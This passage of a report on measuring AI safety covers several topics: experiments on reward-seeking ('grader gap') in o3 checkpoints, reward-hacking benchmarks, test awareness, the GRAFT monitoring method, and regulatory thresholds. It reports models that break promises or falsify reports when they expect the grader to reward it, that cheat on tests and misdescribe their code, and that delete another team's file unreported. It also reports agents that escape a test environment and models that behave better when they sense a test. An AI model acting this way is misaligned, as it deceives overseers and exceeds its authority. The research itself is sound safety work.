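The late checkpoint followed the grader in both conditions. In the condition where it broke the promise only 9% of the time, the leadership wanted completion, so its apparent good behaviour went against its developer's stated wishes. It already broke the promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw the documents, so those about a grader that rewarded completion didn't make it much less honest. The other documents made it more honest. Both sets lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level,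 and the team suspects that they drew attention to honesty in general.

In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but that a grader running software tests would fail an honest refusal. It then made the promise and broke it. In a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

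These figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training. They also come from one training run and mostly short tasks. The grader in the synthetic documents scored code during training on checkable tasks. The definition of reward-seeking also covers reward models built from human preferences, but the experiment doesn't show that training on such a model's scores increases the grader gap by a similar amount.

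### Models whose target was known

The grader gap would be useless if it favoured the grader in every model. To check this, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points over users.

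The results on the other three tests were less clear, because the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users in all three. The team notes that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and that this version had learned its role least well. It had still moved towards users compared with the original. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model than at finding which party the model favours most. Differences between the two sets of documents could bias the gap measured for one checkpoint, but they can't explain a change in that gap between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

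A second check used models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack by changing the files that tested their code. The documents never mentioned this hack. On the choice between one-line lists and loops, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to reward hack. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the gpt-oss model had become more strongly reward-seeking than the Kimi model. This agreement is encouraging, but two models provide only mild evidence.

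### What a good safety score leaves open

A safety score is useful evidence of safety only if safe models are more likely to achieve it than unsafe ones. Suppose 95% of models that keep promises because they value keeping them would pass an honesty test, and so would 94% of models that keep promises because they expect the grader to check. If a model was equally likely to be either kind before the test, passing raises the probability that it is the first kind from 50% to only 50.3%.

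The two kinds can differ greatly in use. The late checkpoint broke its promise 9% of the time when it took honesty to be graded and 87% when it took completion to be graded. For a model like this, an evaluation plainly about honesty would measure 9%. If half of the model's real tasks resemble coding exercises in which only the finished program counts, the rate in use would be 48%. Using ten times as many prompts in the evaluation would only measure the 9% more precisely.

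Overoptimisation is easier to detect than reward-seeking because it lowers the true quality of the answers, which fresh human labels can reveal. A reward-seeking model may give good answers in the test, so human labels would agree with the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, warns that further safety training might not fix the problem, because it may only change what the model believes the grader rewards in that setting.

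A developer could look for reasoning about graders in a model's written thoughts, but this can miss cases. On tests designed to elicit such reasoning, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote it in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including ones where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Such awareness doesn't establish that a model is seeking reward, since it can represent the grader and still do what the user asked.

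### No effect in Olmo 3

vigji tried to replicate the rise in reward-seeking on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), but did not find it. This open model suits the test because its developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

This is a counterexample to the idea that such training always makes models reward-seeking, but it is hard to tell how much weight to give it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results. They had warned that a null result on a new model might mean either no reward-seeking or a poor set-up. One way to tell would be to train a version of Olmo 3 to please its grader and check that the same documents reveal its reward-seeking, as the original team did with gpt-oss-120b.

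Olmo 3 seems to become more aware of tests during training. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The later version mentioned being evaluated roughly twice as often as the earlier one. Across training, such remarks were almost absent at first (about 1%), became much more common with imitation training, dropped sharply with direct preference optimisation and rose again with reinforcement learning. The article cites research by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute showing that such awareness inflates measured safety. Olmo 3 could therefore behave better in tests than in use even if it has no grader gap.

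Different training runs may reward different habits. Apollo Research has since proposed a way to study this with other laboratories. Its *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

### Rewarding good traits directly

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning can spread good habits as well as bad ones. They built a dataset of realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education, and used it to reward traits including truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The training produced broad improvements on several alignment benchmarks.

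OpenAI did not publish the details of its data and training environments, so Samyani and Jozdien (*Beneficial Trait RL*, 2026) built their own. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step, or about 51,000 attempts in all. The model improved on alignment benchmarks and on the trained traits in fields it had not trained on. It was also more resistant to prompts telling it to play a harmful character.

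The results were much weaker on two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough to teach these models much, and that the models had less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible. The second would matter less to a developer, because a model that already does well needs less help.

This work is good evidence against the view that reinforcement learning must make models worse. It doesn't fully establish whether the models acquired the traits or learned that graders reward them, because a grader also scored the benchmarks. The models also improved in new fields and under hostile prompts, so they are less likely to have learned a very narrow lesson. Measuring the grader gap before and after training would address the question more directly.

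### Lower cheating rates in the newest models

Models may also be cheating less often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), written for TechRadar, reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

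OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of its attempts at the test, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. If the test's 25 scenarios and five repetitions mean 125 attempts per model, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated once, and its true rate could be as high as about 4%. In that case, the test can't show that it cheats less than the Claude models, but the gap between these three models and Gemini is too large to be due to chance.

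Results were much worse a few months earlier. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a test by the UK AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. That month, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The tests differ too much to show how far cheating has fallen since then, but the December results are a clear sign that developers can reduce it.

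It is less clear that the new models would cheat as rarely outside a test. In November 2026, peralice ran two Claude models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*).

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
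| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor both with and without the added line, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on that line. But the line removed four-fifths of the remaining cheating in Fable 5.2 and very little in its predecessor. If a model recognises a test without such a line, its measured rate of cheating could be low for the same reason.

The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The table covers a single environment, and peralice picked the prompt line that had seemed most telling in earlier work. Højmark and colleagues avoided interventions like adding a line to the prompt, because a model may respond to the hint that it is being tested rather than to a settled belief about the grader.

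Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan's test gave both the same rate. Some of the attempts the grader marked as cheating seemed honest at first, and peralice suspected faults in the grader. Closer inspection showed that the grader was right. The model had described its solutions using slightly different numbers from those in its code, which concealed a material difference in what the code did. A spot check that relied on the model's description would have missed it.

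### GRAFT: learning to cheat in removable parameters

Developers often use a monitor to flag cheating during training, then lower the reward for what it flags. Monitors make mistakes, though, and penalising the cheating they catch can teach a model to cheat in ways they miss.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose a different use for the monitor in a method called GRAFT. Before training, the developer adds a separate set of parameters to the model. When the monitor flags an attempt, training changes only these extra parameters. Other attempts train the model in the usual way. After training, the developer removes the extra parameters, which also removes much of what the model learned from the flagged attempts.

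The monitor's output never affects the reward, so training does not reward the model for hiding cheats from it. Removing the extra parameters also prevented some kinds of cheating that the monitor had not detected. This may be because detected and undetected cheats depend on much the same learning, most of which ends up in those parameters. The models still improved at the intended tasks.

The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), tested the method on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, in settings where a penalty led the model to cheat undetected. In a larger test, Hu and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on records of stronger models at work, including some records that showed cheating. Qwen3 learned from the records without learning to cheat. The results are promising, but the monitors were simple, and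 even the largest model is small by 2026 standards.

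## Safety thresholds in standards and release decisions

Regulators, customers and developers have to decide whether a model is safe enough to use, not just whether it is safer than another. China's national standard and AILuminate, an industry benchmark, count how many answers break written rules. The EU's code of practice and OpenAI's safety cases call for developers to argue from several kinds of evidence. A reward score is not sufficient under any of the four, though it could be part of the evidence under China's standard.

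### China's pass rates

China's requirements first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee. A national standard followed, GB/T 45654-2025, published as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, not mandatory, but it is meant to support the registration of AI services that can influence public opinion, so their providers have good reason to follow it.

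The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and range from inciting the overthrow of the socialist system to promoting terrorism. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest include privacy breaches, defamation and copyright infringement. The list states the rules needed to measure compliance, but an answer can break them without endangering anyone.

| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass line |
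|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to risky questions, judged by keywords, classifiers or similar means | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused everything would fail the requirement in the last row, and the first version of OpenAI's model trained on human safety data would have failed it too. A general-purpose model must answer questions about China's political system, history and heroes, as well as gender, age and health, so a provider can't pass by making the model avoid sensitive subjects.

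The standard defines a classifier as a model that assigns an input to one or more categories. A cost model with a threshold, like the one in Safe RLHF, could therefore be used for the automatic check if it covered all 31 risks. But people must also judge at least 1,000 answers, and a good result from the classifier can't make up for a bad result from the human judges.

The standard has a similar pair of checks for training data. At least 96% of a sample must pass human review, and at least 98% must pass automatic checks. The higher threshold for automatic checks makes sense because providers may already have filtered the data with the same kind of classifier, which would probably miss the same problems again.

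The 90% threshold applies to an average over very different risks. The question bank must have at least 2,000 questions, but only 20 need to cover each of the seven violations of other people's rights, which include endangering someone's health. A model could fail all 140 of these questions and still give acceptable answers to 93% of the bank. The refusal test might not detect this either, because its questions only have to cover the core-values and discrimination risks.

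The pass rate applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a provider can't use an output filter to raise it, but the test doesn't measure the complete system that people use. The standard suggests training the model on a bank of risky test questions and then testing it again. If those questions overlap with the ones in the official assessment, the pass rate will overstate how well the model handles new questions.

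According to an introductory note to the English translation, it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, given the intense competition and rapid releases in China's AI industry.

### What 300 clean answers prove

The refusal test allows up to 15 mistakes in 300 questions. Suppose a model makes none. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 independent successes is

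(1 − p)^300

A model that fails 1% of the time would still produce a sample with no failures about one time in twenty (probability 0.049). A sample with no failures therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. A model with exactly 15 failures also passes, but its true failure rate could be as high as about 7.6%.

A model that fails on 1% of test questions would fail 10,000 times a day in a service that handles a million requests a day, if every request resembled those questions. Most requests are harmless, and if one in 1,000 resembled the test questions, there would be about ten failures a day. A developer would need about three million tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million.

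The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 300 questions are 30 originals, each worded ten ways, and the model treats every wording of a question alike, the sample contains only 30 independent tests, and the bound rises from 1% to about 10%. Adding more questions of the same kinds would not bound the failure rate on kinds of requests that the bank leaves out, such as a long conversation that gradually becomes dangerous.

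A 90% pass mark also needs a margin for chance. A model that breaks the rules in 11% of its answers would pass a 1,000-question check about one time in six. A regulator would have to set the pass mark above 90% to be confident that the true violation rate was below 10%.

### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that also runs speed tests for AI hardware and software. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, privacy and hate. A written standard defines what counts as a violation in each category. For example, an answer may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one.

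The official test has 12,000 English prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. They are written as if by malicious or vulnerable users, some naive and some with a basic grasp of how to get round safety training. Several language models judge the answers together. Some are safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further on labels from three people for each answer, and others are general models with special instructions. MLCommons keeps the official prompts and the details of the judges secret. If a developer knew the judges, it could use them as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe model. This secrecy is a sensible defence against Goodhart's law, but it prevents outsiders from checking the judges.

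The score S is the percentage of answers that the judges classify as violations. MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

S* = S(tested system) / S(reference system)

MLCommons sets the reference at the worse score of the two safest systems with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The grades from Poor to Very Good depend on the ratio of a system's score to this reference, and only Excellent has an absolute limit. MLCommons lists the cut-offs in its report on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024.

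| Grade | Ratio to the reference | Violent crimes | Indiscriminate weapons | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | – | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to 0.5 | Up to 10.9% | Up to 12.2% | Up to 5.6% |
| Good | Up to 1.5 | Up to 32.6% | Up to 36.6% | Up to 16.7% |
| Fair | Up to 3 | Up to 65.1% | Up to 73.2% | Up to 33.3% |

A system can therefore be "Very Good" on violent crimes while the judges flag about one answer in nine. The limits for indiscriminate weapons, arguably the worst hazard to get wrong, are the most lenient of the 12 because the reference system did worst there. These percentages include false alarms, and every prompt is an attempt to get a bad answer, so ordinary users would see far fewer violations. But a buyer would probably not guess from "Very Good" that the limit is this high.

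MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems from 2024, of which four were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B each got Fair on their own and Good with output moderation. A complete system can therefore get a different grade from the model alone, so a buyer needs to know which one MLCommons tested.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall AILuminate grade was Very Good, which means it gave at most half as many violating answers as the reference system. The grade is based on the percentage of violating answers, which has a real zero and can, at least in principle, be checked by having people relabel the answers. A reward score of 2.1 can't be interpreted this way, because it has no fixed zero and doesn't refer to a written rule.

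The grade still depends partly on the reference system. Suppose a system breaks the rules in 8% of its answers and the reference system does so in 20%. The ratio is 0.4 and the grade is Very Good. If a later reference system breaks the rules in only 10%, the ratio rises to 0.8 and the grade falls to Good, although the tested system hasn't changed. Ghosh and colleagues intend the reference to become stricter as small open models improve. That encourages progress, but a contract or law that required "Good" would set a different standard each year.

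### Errors in the judges

Ghosh and colleagues report that judge errors were the largest source of uncertainty they observed. They designed the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so the judges raise many false alarms, and the margin of error for one system can span several grades. Because the reference system's score has the same bias, the researchers expect the effect on grades to be substantially smaller.

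Dividing by the reference doesn't fully cancel the bias, however. In a draft of its later jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons reports that the judge missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable answers. Suppose the reference system truly breaks the rules in 10% of its answers and a new system in 2%. The true ratio is 0.2, well inside Very Good. A judge with those error rates would flag 35.0% of the reference system's answers and 30.8% of the new system's. The ratio would then be 0.88, and the new system would only get Good.

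False alarms pull every ratio towards 1 and hide real differences between systems. They also make the top grade unreachable, because a perfectly safe system would score 29.7% and the limit is 0.1%. The original benchmark's judges may well be more accurate than this. MLCommons describes the draft's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions", which is fair.

The benchmark is also a poor guide to how models withstand determined attackers. In the jailbreak test, 35 of 39 text models got a lower grade than under normal conditions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that several frontier models were rated Very Good or Good in standard use, but that models' defences weaken under deliberate attack. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval adapted its attacks to the model it was testing, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer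 than five steps. A fixed list of prompts measures only the initial rate, so it understates the success of a persistent attacker, which would be closer to 78%.

### An index that counts refusals of harmless requests

AILuminate counts only violations, so a model that refused everything could get an excellent grade. *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, avoids this with a newer index. The index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

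The index uses five sets of tests, one of which checks whether models still refuse under common jailbreaking techniques. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. For now it leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, because the right answer in those areas depends on judgement or context. This makes the score easier to defend, but it covers only part of what "safety" usually means.

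A weighted average allows a model to make up for harmful answers by being helpful, which China's two separate limits on refusals don't. Suppose refusals have twice the weight of helpful answers. (These weights are only for illustration.)

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Combined score | China's refusal limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 96% | 96.7 | Pass |
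| B | 95.5% | 99% | 96.7 | Pass |
| C | 94% | 100% | 96.0 | Fail |
| D | 100% | 90% | 96.7 | Fail |

Models A, B and D have the same combined score, but B answers 4.5% of harmful requests and D answers none. A hospital and a bomb-disposal school might want different models from this list, and the two original percentages would help them choose, but the combined score wouldn't.

Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without safety classifiers, and tests other models through their developers' own services, to imitate what a motivated attacker could use. This is reasonable, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers off, but it means that the index compares some models on their own with some complete systems.

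### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union uses a numerical threshold to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, but not whether their models are safe. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for developers of such models.

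Developers who sign the chapter agree to assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they define measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, explain why the risk at a given tier is acceptable, and add a safety margin. They then test the model, estimate the risk, monitor the model after release and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. They report the results and their reasons for going ahead to the European Commission's AI Office.

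The Code doesn't set a maximum failure rate, a minimum number of test prompts or a required score on any benchmark. A developer could include reward scores in its report but would still have to explain what they show about each risk. The Code also calls for evaluations that guard against models deceiving their testers, which matters if a model adapts its behaviour to what the grader appears to reward.

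Because of this flexibility, two developers can set different tiers for the same risk, and the AI Office has to judge each argument separately. By contrast, anyone with the test results can check whether a model refused 95% of the questions in a Chinese assessment. But a fixed list of prompts for cyberattacks would soon be out of date, because models' abilities in that area change every few months.

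Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed it in August 2025 as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act, and developers who don't sign must show compliance by other means. The duties themselves are law and have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act, the Commission can enforce them, including with fines, from 2 August 2026.

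### GPT-6.1 Astra and safety cases

OpenAI has used more than one kind of threshold in its decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. That threshold is based on what a model can do, so a very well-behaved model could still cross it. OpenAI uses it to determine how strong its safeguards need to be.

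Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

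This is a clear improvement on the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025. This time OpenAI had tests for the relevant behaviour and acted on the results, at some commercial cost. But OpenAI also wrote the standards, ran the tests and made the decision, so although the case shows that a company can enforce a threshold on itself, it doesn't show that a company always will.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day of the Reuters report. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already use them. OpenAI now thinks that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents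 of model misbehaviour. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring unexpected behaviour.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company tests alignment before staff use the model and closely monitors its behaviour afterwards. OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

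In a safety case, a test score is evidence for one step of the argument. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot won't give users instructions for making a nerve agent. A low violation rate on 1,000 prompts supports the claim for similar prompts. The developer would also have to show that the filter works with the reward model and number of samples used in the real service, that skilled attackers failed to get round it, and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. A reviewer can reject the case over one weak step, even if the average score is high. However, a persuasive argument can hide a bad assumption, and a regulator may lack the expertise to judge the argument.

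### For and against a single number

The best argument for a single number is that it lets outsiders compare models. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites research which found that, of 102 safety benchmarks that had appeared since 2018, developers had used only 12 on the leading models by March 2024. Because each developer could choose which tests to report, Kaiyom and colleagues ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models to make comparison possible. Ghosh and colleagues also want one overall grade, so that people without technical training can answer questions such as "Should I buy this system?"

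A number is also easier to enforce than a safety case, about which two experts can disagree in good faith. A regulator can write "95%" into a rule, and a court can decide whether a company met it. An automatic judge can also produce the number far faster than people can. Having three people judge each of AILuminate's 12,000 answers would take 36,000 judgements for every system and every update.

These arguments support a common test with a fixed pass line. A reward score also takes little compute to produce, but its scale differs between developers and can change with each retraining, so scores are not comparable and a pass line based on them is not enforceable.

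Even with a good common test, the main arguments against a single number are that it can hide a total failure on a few risks, as the Chinese average can, that it gives developers a target to train for, and that it may measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper, Richard Ren and colleagues used a statistical method to reduce many language models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning to one general capability score per model. They then checked how closely safety benchmark results followed that score.

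Scores on several safety benchmarks, including popular tests of truthfulness and knowledge about ethics, correlated closely with general capability. If the correlation is 0.8, differences in general capability account for 64% of the variation in the safety results. A developer could then present a larger model as safer without having done any work on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Other benchmarks, including tests of resistance to jailbreaks, did not follow capability. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge.

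A safety test that correlates with general capability can still be useful. Someone who asks a chatbot about medication is safer if the answer is correct, whatever made it correct. But a rising score on such a test is poor evidence that a particular safety method works. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with general capability. Artificial Analysis plots each model's safety score and refusal rate against its intelligence score, which makes the correlation easy to check for its own index.
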